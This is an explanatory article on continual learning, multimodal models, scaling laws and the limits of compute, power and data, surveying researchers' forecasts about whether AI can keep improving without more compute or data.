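# Continual learning, multimodal models, and whether AI can keep improving without more compute or data

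## How AI models gain capability, and what could limit it

Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are neural networks trained on very large collections of text and, increasingly, images, sound and video. For most of the past decade, developers improved them mainly by using more computing power ("compute") for training. Many researchers now expect the next large gains to come from other approaches. Some look to continual learning, in which a model acquires new knowledge and skills one after another without losing the old ones. Others look to multimodal training, in which one model works across text, images, sound and video. Researchers also disagree about what would happen if compute or training data stopped growing. Better methods might sustain progress on their own, or they might themselves depend on more compute and data.

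### Training, and why it stops at release

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, with a number, called a weight, on each connection between units. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them until the network produces useful outputs.

In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training aims to reduce the loss, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning, defines as the average of −log P over all tokens, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A model that gave the correct token a one-in-seven chance every time would have a loss of about 1.95. According to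 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

A pretrained model can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right. Automatic checks have been important for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering.

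A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a journalistic survey of the problem, gives practical reasons for this. If every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could make the model racist, and well-meaning ones would probably wear away its original training. The article also quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi, who says that safety tests done before release might no longer hold for a model that has changed since. Developers do update deployed models by further fine-tuning, so "frozen" weights are fixed only between updates, and ordinary conversations don't change them.

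### Learning after release

In the standard formal setting for continual learning, set out by Chen and colleagues, a model trains on a sequence of tasks, each with its own data, and has to end up good at all of them. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, a sharp drop in earlier abilities when the network trains on something new. It happens because old and new knowledge share the same weights. If developers train a model on legal text alone, the training objective counts only errors on legal text, so the algorithm will change any weight that reduces those errors, including weights that an earlier skill depended on. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models.

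Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new things. Freezing every weight would prevent forgetting but also eliminate plasticity, so a method that protects old knowledge by restricting updates must still let the weights change enough to learn from new data.

A model can also use new information without any change to its weights. Suppose a shop cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14. It could fine-tune its assistant on the new policy, which would change the weights, or it could put the policy into the model's input each time. The second method is in-context learning, and it lasts only while the text remains in the context window, the amount of input the model can take in at once. By early 2026, several models had context windows of one to two million tokens, according to Transformer. The shop could also use external memory, keeping the policy in a database that the system searches when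 a customer asks. External memory still relies on in-context learning, because the retrieved passage has to enter the input before the model can use it. Claude's apparent memory of a user works the same way, with the system storing notes from past chats and looking them up.

A modality is a kind of input or output, such as text, images, audio, video or robot actions. In late fusion, developers train separate parts, such as a vision encoder and a language model, and then join them. Developers train a native multimodal model on several modalities together from the start, an approach also called early fusion.

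### The scaling law

How much does more training buy? Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters (for present purposes, weights), on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would incur, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a model of finite size, and B/D^b the extra loss from training it on finite data. The constants A, B, a and b come from the experiments.

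The original estimates of those constants were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the reported formula fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. The published constants implied an ideal of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's team had trained its own model, Chinchilla, on 20. The refitted constants (E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, b = 0.3658) imply an ideal of about 20.

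The table shows the refitted formula's results for Chinchilla and some hypothetical successors. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D floating-point operations (FLOP), so increasing either N or D tenfold requires ten times the compute.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | A/N^a | B/D^b | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.974 |
| 700 billion | 1.4 trillion | 10× | 0.0366 | 0.0752 | 1.929 |
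| 7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 100× | 0.0164 | 0.0752 | 1.909 |
| unlimited | 1.4 trillion | unlimited | 0 | 0.0752 | 1.892 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.886 |

When only the parameters grow, the first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.045 and the next by 0.020. Because the data term stays fixed, no model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens can get below a loss of 1.892, however large it is. A hundredfold increase in compute, split evenly between size and data, gives a lower loss than an infinitely large model trained on the original data. Likewise, a 70-billion-parameter model with unlimited text could not get below about 1.899.

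The formula is a fit to past runs, and other formulas have been proposed. *Skaling* (2026) compares its own alternative with the formula on one set of runs. The alternative cut the error for models larger than those in the fit from 1.48 to 0.47, though the two were nearly equal at the farthest extrapolation. However, *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the Chinchilla fitting method as "widely used". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 ratio minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and a developer who expects heavy use may prefer a smaller model trained on more text because it is cheaper to run. Lower loss also doesn't guarantee a better product. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws.

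### Getting more from the same compute

Algorithmic progress is a fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The name is slightly misleading because the usual measurements also include gains from better data, according to a newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development.

Suppose an old method needs 9 × 10^24 FLOP to reach some level of loss and a new one needs 3 × 10^24. The new method needs a third of the compute, so it is a 3x gain. A lab that spends the full 9 × 10^24 FLOP on the new method gets what the old method would have delivered for 2.7 × 10^25. That larger figure is the lab's effective compute, its physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If physical compute grew fivefold a year and methods improved threefold, effective compute would grow fifteenfold. If physical compute then stopped growing,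 threefold would be left, provided that methods kept improving at the old pace. Much of the dispute over fixed inputs is about that proviso. (Published estimates of the actual rate mostly come to several-fold a year, with very wide error bars.)

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, turned the idea into a procedure for improvements made after pre-training:

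1. Measure the performance of a model trained with compute C without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance with the improvement, at the same C.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would have needed to match the better score.
4. Divide C′ by C. The result is the compute-equivalent gain.

Davidson and colleagues discuss Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much training compute, so on these tests tool use was worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. The fine-tuning took about 0.1 per cent as much compute as pre-training. But a calculator does little to improve a model's writing, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a gain on one benchmark may not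 be worth the same multiple of training compute overall.

The 3x example also assumes that the factor is the same for small and large training runs. Some changes of method are scale-dependent, meaning that their compute-equivalent gain grows with the compute used, so a lab with little compute benefits less from them. Finding improvements also takes compute. Labs test ideas in trial runs, which use what researchers call experimental compute, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research and development accounts for most of AI companies' compute spending. A shortage of chips would therefore limit research as well as the final training run.

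### How fast training compute has grown

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026, 5 November edition) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months and rising roughly 10,000-fold overall. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x for the annual growth and lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run.

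The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, more slowly than the compute used in training runs. Training compute could grow faster than chip supply partly because runs got longer and partly because leading labs took a growing share of the world's chips, but neither trend can continue indefinitely. Epoch AI estimates that run length has grown 1.4x a year and that by around 2027 (90 per cent interval 2025 to 2029) it will reach about nine months, beyond which longer runs stop making economic sense. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at 20 to 30 per cent of global AI compute in 2025. That share can double about twice, after which the labs' compute can grow only as fast as total production.

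### What could run short, and when

Chips used to be the obvious constraint. Liu (2026) reports in *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* that research firms at an industry forum in October 2026 named power, construction speed, immature technology and funding as further constraints.

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* page reports that the record power capacity of a single data centre is doubling every ten months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* projects that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, and that planned American power supply can probably support runs of about 10 gigawatts. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* relays a warning that power demand could halt new construction by 2030. The tenfold gap in its title, though, seems to come from comparing growth rates (19 per cent a year for data-centre demand, 2 per cent for the grid),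 not from data centres needing ten times the power available. Slow construction looks less likely to limit AI than it once did. Epoch AI previously expected Meta's Hyperion data centre to arrive in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects it to hold the equivalent of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice as many as the largest known site today.

Memory is currently the tightest part of the chip supply. The head of Taiwan's Team Group thinks supply and demand are unlikely to balance before late 2028 (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). Micron's chief executive expects supply to be "much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 (Engadget, *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*). Both men sell memory, which is a reason to discount their forecasts somewhat, but their dates roughly agree.

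Money may limit AI progress more than any physical shortage. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. By May 2026, capital spending on AI across the industry was approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI argues that once the top labs hold most of the chips, they could keep adding compute at their recent pace only if the total build-out accelerated, with "dramatic economic changes".

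Forecasts of when these limits will slow growth differ by a few years. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* finds continued growth to 2030 feasible, and lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely causes of a slowdown. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. The two disagree less than they seem to, because the first is mostly about what is feasible, not what will happen.

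Human-written text is the remaining limit. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. Their 80 per cent interval for when developers will have used all of it is 2026 to 2032. At 20 tokens per parameter, the stock would support a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, which they expected in 2028. That is a hundred times the training compute of Grok 4, or just under three years of growth at 5x a year. If developers train on five times more data than is compute-optimal, they would use the full stock by 2027 instead.

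In 2022, the estimate from the same line of work was about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, projected to run out by 2024. The estimate rose after other researchers found that models trained on carefully filtered web pages can outperform those trained on curated collections, and that models can train on the same text several times without much harm.

Using up the stock of data would not stop progress at once, because developers could keep adding parameters, as in the middle rows of the table. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that, with data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, adding parameters could improve models by at most about as much as a further hundredfold increase in compute would if parameters and data grew together. The gains would then level off. At the recent rate of growth, compute increases a hundredfold in about three years.

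## Who expects continual learning and multimodality next, and who doubts it

A model that could learn from the work it does after release would not depend only on the remaining stock of human text. Researchers disagree about how far away such a model is, and some think AI could transform the economy without one. Some count it as learning only if the model's weights change, while others would accept a fixed model that uses notes and a long context so well that nobody could tell the difference.

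### Patel's argument from on-the-job learning

Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on which several of these researchers have appeared, wrote in June 2025 that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to get language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and co-write essays. He rated their work "5/10", which he found impressive, but it did not improve. He argued that a human editor notices what the host likes and what the audience responds to, and gets better over months, while the user of a model can only keep rewriting the instructions.

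He compares this to a saxophone teacher who sends each student away at the first mistake and writes instructions for the next one. Nobody would learn to play the instrument just by reading the instructions, however good they became.

Patel admits that models improve within a session. After he has rewritten a few paragraphs of a shared essay, the model's suggestions for the next paragraph get better, but it loses that improvement when the session ends. Summaries of old sessions only partly solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, often reversed an optimisation it had worked out with him because the summary left out the reason for it.

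Patel thought that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, AI would have eliminated less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment. Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, had told him that AI would automate white-collar tasks within five years even if progress stalled. Patel gave a 50 per cent chance that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as quickly and easily as a human. His example was an AI video editor that, after six months, would understand his preferences as well as a human editor would.

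Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied under Patel's essay, thought that people and models differ only in degree in how they learn on the job. People learn mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, and reinforcement learning can do something similar. Models currently do it worse because they judge their own work unreliably and learn little from each example, but Greenblatt thought both were improving. He suspected that ordinary fine-tuning with a bit of reinforcement learning would be enough for Patel's podcast tasks, and that nobody had yet packaged it as an easy feature.

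He also argued that if models matched human sample efficiency, learning as much as people do from the same amount of computation, existing chips would be enough to produce vastly superhuman AI. A human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and AI companies would soon be doing training runs of 10^27 FLOP, more than 3,000 times as much. Greenblatt expected AI to automate AI research before anyone achieved that efficiency.

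Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds that continual learning would arrive by the end of 2028. He expected AI systems that write code to speed up research, bringing forward inventions that would otherwise arrive around 2032. In the scenario, developers achieve continual learning clumsily, by fine-tuning models on workplace data every week and eventually every day.

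Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, based a second argument on AI companies' purchases of practice environments that teach models to navigate a browser or build a financial model in Excel. If models were about to learn on the job, he reasoned, there would be no point in training them on each program in advance, so the spending suggests that the companies don't expect such learning soon. He considered the reply that teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately, and accepted it for browsers but not for the local knowledge that most jobs require. For example, a biologist he met had been deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. Developers could easily train a classifier for that, but it wouldn't be worthwhile to build one for each laboratory's way of preparing slides, and then another for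 the next small task.

By then he also expected continual learning to arrive more gradually. In June he had written that a model that could learn on the job might quickly become superintelligent as its copies pooled what they learned. In December he predicted that companies would probably release something they called continual learning in 2026, that it would be real progress, and that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He expected diminishing returns from deployment too, since the millionth AI consultant would be unlikely to learn much that the other 999,999 hadn't.

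Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed that this ability is missing when he appeared on Patel's podcast in November 2025. He emphasised generalisation, at which he thinks models do "dramatically worse than people". If he is right, updating a model's weights after release would not be enough, because a model that learns narrow lessons from its training would probably learn narrow lessons from its work too.

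In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy, another founding member of OpenAI, comparing a useful agent to an employee or intern. Karpathy says agents can't yet fill that role partly because they are weak at multimodality and lack continual learning, and he expects fixing their shortcomings to take about a decade. Transformer reports that he thinks continual learning is only "three or four or five" big papers away. The two estimates are compatible because the decade covers all the shortcomings he lists.

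### A world too large for any fixed model

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thinks the problem extends well beyond office work. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital interview, he and Javed, his former student and fellow co-founder of the company Oak Lab, explain what they call the big world hypothesis. The world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents, so no agent can model all of it accurately. An agent can at best learn an approximation that suits its present surroundings, and it has to learn again when they change. Larger models would still have this problem, because even two of the largest systems in the world couldn't model each other.

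Sutton calls synthetic data "a big mistake" for the same reason. The program that generates the data describes a much smaller world than the real one, and Javed adds that humans still have to decide which generated data are any good. Sonya Huang, one of the interviewers, objected that many newer self-driving companies train mainly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers keep finding and correcting differences between the simulator and the road. He would rather have agents build and correct their own simulators.

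The hypothesis gives a good reason for an agent to keep adapting, but it doesn't show that the weights must change, since new text in the context also adapts a model to its surroundings. Javed allows that an agent can keep some of what it learns in the context, but he thinks the weights must be able to change too. His example is people who lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, and over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. An AI assistant probably wouldn't often need to relearn anything so basic, though a robot might.

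Today's methods can't learn continually, according to Javed, because training on one new example at a time causes catastrophic forgetting. Sutton considers such forgetting "totally curable", partly through his own continual backpropagation algorithm, and hopes to have far better continual learning in "the next couple years". Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) outlines the system he has in mind, in which every component keeps learning and each weight has its own adjustable learning speed. But Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch rather than apply the new algorithms to a finished one. The results would be worse at first, and he thinks the large labs have invested too much in their current products to accept that.

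### Learning as children do

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) starts from child development. A toddler with a new toy can choose freely between trying things at random, copying another child and following an adult's instructions. In AI development, engineers make these choices before release.

Their proposed design has three parts. System A learns by observation, for example by predicting what happens next in a video. System B learns by action, adjusting its behaviour to increase its reward over time. A's predictions reduce some of B's trial and error, and B's actions provide more informative data for A. System M takes over a job that engineers do now. It selects what to learn from and in which mode, using signals such as prediction error and uncertainty.

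Each part needs the others to be working already. Dupoux and colleagues therefore propose to find good starting points by a process like evolution. An inner loop plays out one agent's life in a simulated environment, and at each step i the agent updates A and B:

A(i+1), B(i+1) = Update(M, A(i), B(i), environment)

M stays fixed throughout the life. An outer loop then scores the whole life and adjusts φ, the numbers that specify M and the initial A and B, much as a genome would.

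The main difficulty is that the search would take a great deal of compute, even if the resulting learner needed little data. A complete life gives the outer loop a single data point, so the search would take millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points of its own. Dupoux and colleagues think that fully autonomous systems able to learn across many fields are "probably decades away".

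### Why Anthropic's researchers expect it sooner

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Patel's argument on the Big Technology Podcast on 30 July 2025, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said that reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but that reinforcement learning overcame it once models could write out their working. He saw "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was a similar problem and would "fall to scale, plus a slightly different way of thinking about things". (Transformer quotes the remark without the "maybe".) He didn't say what the evidence was, and the progress on reasoning is not much reason to expect the same for continual learning.

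In Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei sees "a good chance" of solving continual learning within a year or two. He also thinks solving it may not matter much, because existing training combined with in-context learning might be enough for what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center".

Patel put his argument about practice environments to Amodei, who answered that Anthropic doesn't build them to cover every skill. GPT-1 was trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised badly. Generalisation began with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise better too as the range of tasks widens. He could then explain the spending without conceding Patel's point, provided that the skills carry over to jobs the models haven't practised. He said that they already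 do so substantially, but he gave no figures and had a little doubt about work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel.

Amodei said that a new employee might take six months to understand a company's code, while a model reads it into its context and starts work. But Patel thought programming was unusual because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already in the code.

Patel then asked when an AI could match a human video editor with six months' experience, which is almost exactly the test he had set for 2032. Amodei guessed one to three years, or between early 2027 and early 2029, but called this more like a 50/50 hunch.

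His colleague Sholto Douglas went further and predicted that continual learning would be "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. gu-log's blog post *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces the remark to the No Priors podcast. He does not define "satisfying" in the quoted passage, so it is unclear how strong the prediction is.

### Doing without it

Nathan Lambert, of the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that continual learning needs its own solution. In a passage quoted by the publication Transformer, he calls it "the ultimate algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that attracts more attention from researchers than it deserves. He expects further scaling to produce "something indistinguishable from how humans do it, for free". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes the weaker claim that language models would have a transformational impact even if they stayed near their current level and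 never learned continually.

Mowshowitz could be right even if Lambert is wrong. Amodei made a similar argument in July 2025, when he asked his interviewer to imagine ten million Nobel-winning biologists who couldn't absorb new information. They would have obvious limits but would still make many breakthroughs. Patel's estimate of less than 25 per cent of white-collar employment directly challenges this argument, because most jobs involve more local detail than biology in the abstract. Mowshowitz replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, where he is less sceptical than Patel about the pace of progress.

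Two forum posts make the case for memory in more detail. *When Memories Get Good* reports that newer models bring up irrelevant stored notes less than earlier ones did. It predicts that "prosaic" continual learning, based on notes and long contexts, will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares the problem to building aircraft, where designers succeeded without copying the flapping of wings. The analogy holds if written notes can contain everything a worker needs to know, and Patel uses his example of saxophone students to argue that they can't.

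Lambert also worries that companies would use models that learn from each user the way social media companies use their feeds, so given the industry's current direction, he would prefer that such models not be released to the public.

### Images, screens and the physical world

Some of the same people think that AI needs more than language. Dupoux and colleagues complain that spatial and physical reasoning have been neglected, and one remedy they discuss is the world model, a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions. A robot with a good world model could plan its movements instead of learning them by trial and error. Some world models, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, generate the predicted pixels. V-JEPA, which LeCun helped to develop at Meta, predicts a compressed description of the scene instead. Dupoux and colleagues say this approach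 models physics better and transfers quickly to robots, though LeCun is not a neutral judge. They also think a system has to act as well as watch video, because one that only observes has trouble telling correlation from causation.

Sutton estimates that language is "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence" and admires squirrels for getting into bird feeders despite the obstacles people put in the way. Patel summarises Sutton's position as being that a language model learns what a human would say next, but not how the world changes in response to an action.

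In July 2025, the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz told Amodei that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks human-level AI might need a couple of new techniques. Amodei replied that Anthropic develops new techniques every day.

Amodei and Patel discuss images mostly in connection with office work. In February 2026 Amodei said that computer use, in which a model reads a screen and operates the programs on it, was one of the things holding back deployment. He recalled that scores on OSWorld, a test of this skill, had risen from about 15 per cent to 65–70 per cent in fifteen months. On this view, products need vision whether or not it makes models more intelligent in general.

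Douglas and Bricken told Patel in 2025 that they expected AI to use computers reliably by the end of 2026, well enough for a user to say "Go do my taxes". Patel estimated that AI would be able to do a small business's taxes in 2028. He argued that developers have no large archive of recorded computer use to train on, that images take more compute to process than text, and that a model might have to work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded.

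### The forecasts so far

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken | by June 2025 | Reliable computer use | End of 2026 |
| Patel | December 2025 | Companies release something they call continual learning | End of 2026 |
| Douglas | for 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | End of 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | "Good chance" of solving continual learning | Early 2028 |
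| Sutton | 2026 | Far better continual learning in neural networks | About 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning on the job | End of 2028 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Even odds of matching an experienced video editor | Early 2029 |
| Patel | June 2025 | Even odds of human-like learning in any white-collar job | 2032 |

The evidence from 2026 counts against Douglas's forecast about continual learning. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, including Malik, wrote in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (July 2026) that the field largely treats the problem as context management, which means choosing what to put into the model's input.

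Tab and Composer, two models from the code-editor company Cursor, are partial exceptions. Javed gave them as examples of deployed continual learning. As he understands it, Cursor gathers data from thousands or millions of users and then updates the shared weights in one batch. This resembles the early stages of Kokotajlo's scenario, but a user can't teach a private copy of the model anything. Start-ups are trying to change that. Engram, the subject of Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to put each team's knowledge into a model's weights. In Sequoia Capital's *Continual Learning*, Arjun Karanam of Trajectory says companies throw away trillions of tokens of agents' interactions that they could use for training.

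Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, sets a much higher standard in Transformer. A system that learned as people do would gather its own training data from new experiences, identify the problem it was trying to solve, and absorb the results without overwriting old memories. Nothing Cursor does comes close to that. Liu thought Nested Learning, a Google method that had raised hopes in late 2025, probably just made models "forget a little bit less". On a looser reading, a fixed model with a very good memory might count as "satisfying", but then Douglas's forecast would hardly differ from Lambert's view that no special solution is necessary.

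Patel's December forecast fits these developments better, since he expected early and incomplete versions, though he was thinking of the leading AI labs, not a code editor. According to StationLM, the topics of his 7 August 2026 episode, "8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning", include business customers' dependence on a single AI supplier and the alignment of models that keep updating.

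## The arguments over progress with fixed compute and data

Whether AI could keep improving without more compute or data depends on which compute and which data stop growing. People in this debate often have different limits in mind.

| What stops growing | What could still grow |
|---|---|
| Compute for any one training run | Trial runs, and compute for running finished models |
| Experimental compute | The final training run, and research that needs few trials |
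| The total stock of chips | Any one use of the chips, at the expense of the others |
| The stock of data | Compute, and synthetic data if the limit covers only human text |

Freezing the size of training runs is the mildest limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A lab in that position could stop enlarging its final runs and still use more compute for the rest of its research. Something close to this may already have happened. Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

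A fixed stock of chips is a much stricter limit, because more experiments would then mean less compute for training or for customers. Someone who thinks improvements come from experiments could reasonably expect progress to continue if training runs stopped growing, but not if the stock of chips did. Someone who attributes most of the progress to better training data might worry a great deal about data and little about chips. A researcher who expects models to generate and check their own mathematics problems could be unconcerned about a shortage of human text but still think more compute is necessary.

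### The case for continued progress

People learn a great deal from little data and computation, so better learning methods than today's must be possible. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make much the same comparison as Greenblatt, putting thirty years of human learning at 10^24 FLOP. They suppose that training the first AI able to do all of an AI company's research will take 10^28 FLOP, or 10,000 times as much, with an uncertainty range of 100 to 1 million times. They guess that learning could become 10^4 to 10^10 times more efficient than the brain's, since slow signals and short lives limited what evolution could produce.

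The brain is weaker evidence that researchers can reach such efficiency on existing chips, because evolution developed the brain's hardware and learning methods together, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge. The argument is also weaker if data is fixed. The largest item on their list of gains beyond the brain, up to 100,000-fold, is based on the brain having about 10^14 synapses but taking in only about 10^9 "data points", counting one a second. By the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that network is far too large for its data. A smaller network might match it with much less compute, but it would need more training data.

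Efficiency has also risen for years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that training compute grows about 4.5x a year, with a further 3x from more efficient training and another 3x from improvements after pre-training. It concludes that the best models improve as if compute were growing more than 30x a year. If training compute stopped growing and the other two trends continued, they would still improve as if it were growing 9x a year. The 3x for improvements after pre-training is an informal estimate from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. Ho's own best guess for all software progress is similar, at 10x a year, with an 80 per cent interval of 2x to 50x.

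Nearly all of these estimates come from years in which compute was growing quickly, so they don't show that methods would have improved as fast without that growth. A more relevant comparison is between GPT-3 and OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, which used about as much training compute and does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates from such comparisons that efficiency rose 2x to 5x a year. This is good evidence that a training run of fixed size can produce a much better model. But it doesn't show much about progress with fixed experimental compute, because OpenAI had years of larger experiments to draw on by the time it trained gpt-oss-20b.

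AI systems could also do the research. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that once AI can fully automate AI research, better AI would produce better software, which would produce better AI, possibly at an accelerating pace and without more hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that global research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. But the 500-fold figure includes growth in compute, so it overstates what AI labour could contribute with a fixed stock of chips.

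Davidson and Houlden do hold compute constant. They imagine replacing each researcher at an AI company with 30 equally able AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much research labour. In a simple version of their model, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour when experimental compute is fixed. Thinking 30 times as fast therefore speeds up progress by a factor of 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a smaller factor of 30^0.3, or about 2.8, because they partly duplicate one another's work. Together, the two changes make software progress about 15 times as fast. After comparing this with surveys of AI researchers, Davidson and Houlden settled on a more cautious median of 8 and a range of 2 to 32.

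What happens next depends on how many times software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. (Above one, progress speeds up.) Davidson and Houlden began with a measured value of 1.4 for computer vision and raised it to about 4 to take account of smarter models and improvements after pre-training. They then made three reductions:

- to about 3, because experimental compute would no longer be growing
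- to about 1.7, because researchers could no longer pick the easy improvements that appear at each new scale of hardware
- to about 1.2, because returns would worsen as software approached its limits.

With these and other guesses, their simulations gave roughly a 60 per cent chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and a 20 per cent chance that more than ten would. They warn against taking more than one significant figure seriously. Their definition of software also includes data, so even if the simulations are right, they don't show what would happen if data ran out.

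Finally, developers can improve a model after pre-training, as the Toolformer example showed. Ho's survey puts most of these improvements at 5x to 30x each, and the first reasoning models at about 10x on science and mathematics benchmarks. Many of them work by having the model calculate for longer before it answers. This is possible if only pre-training compute is fixed, but if the stock of chips is fixed too, longer answers leave less compute for other uses. Davidson and Houlden suspect that returns diminish sharply when developers keep improving the same base model.

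### The case against

The most direct objection is that the large gains may appear only at large scale. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, illustrates this with a hypothetical case in which the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was N times as efficient as its predecessor at 2018 scale and 10N times as efficient at 2025 scale. If developers had switched to it in 2018 and then only built larger models, the usual methods would still have measured a further tenfold gain from algorithmic progress. Small-scale experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggest that much of the measured progress depended on scale in this way.

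Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The reverse happens too. Ho points out that training on human preferences and training for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model as weak as GPT-2, and that researchers could only find out whether these methods worked by trying them on larger models. Without spare chips, even a lab with brilliant AI researchers would have no way to tell which of its many ideas were good.

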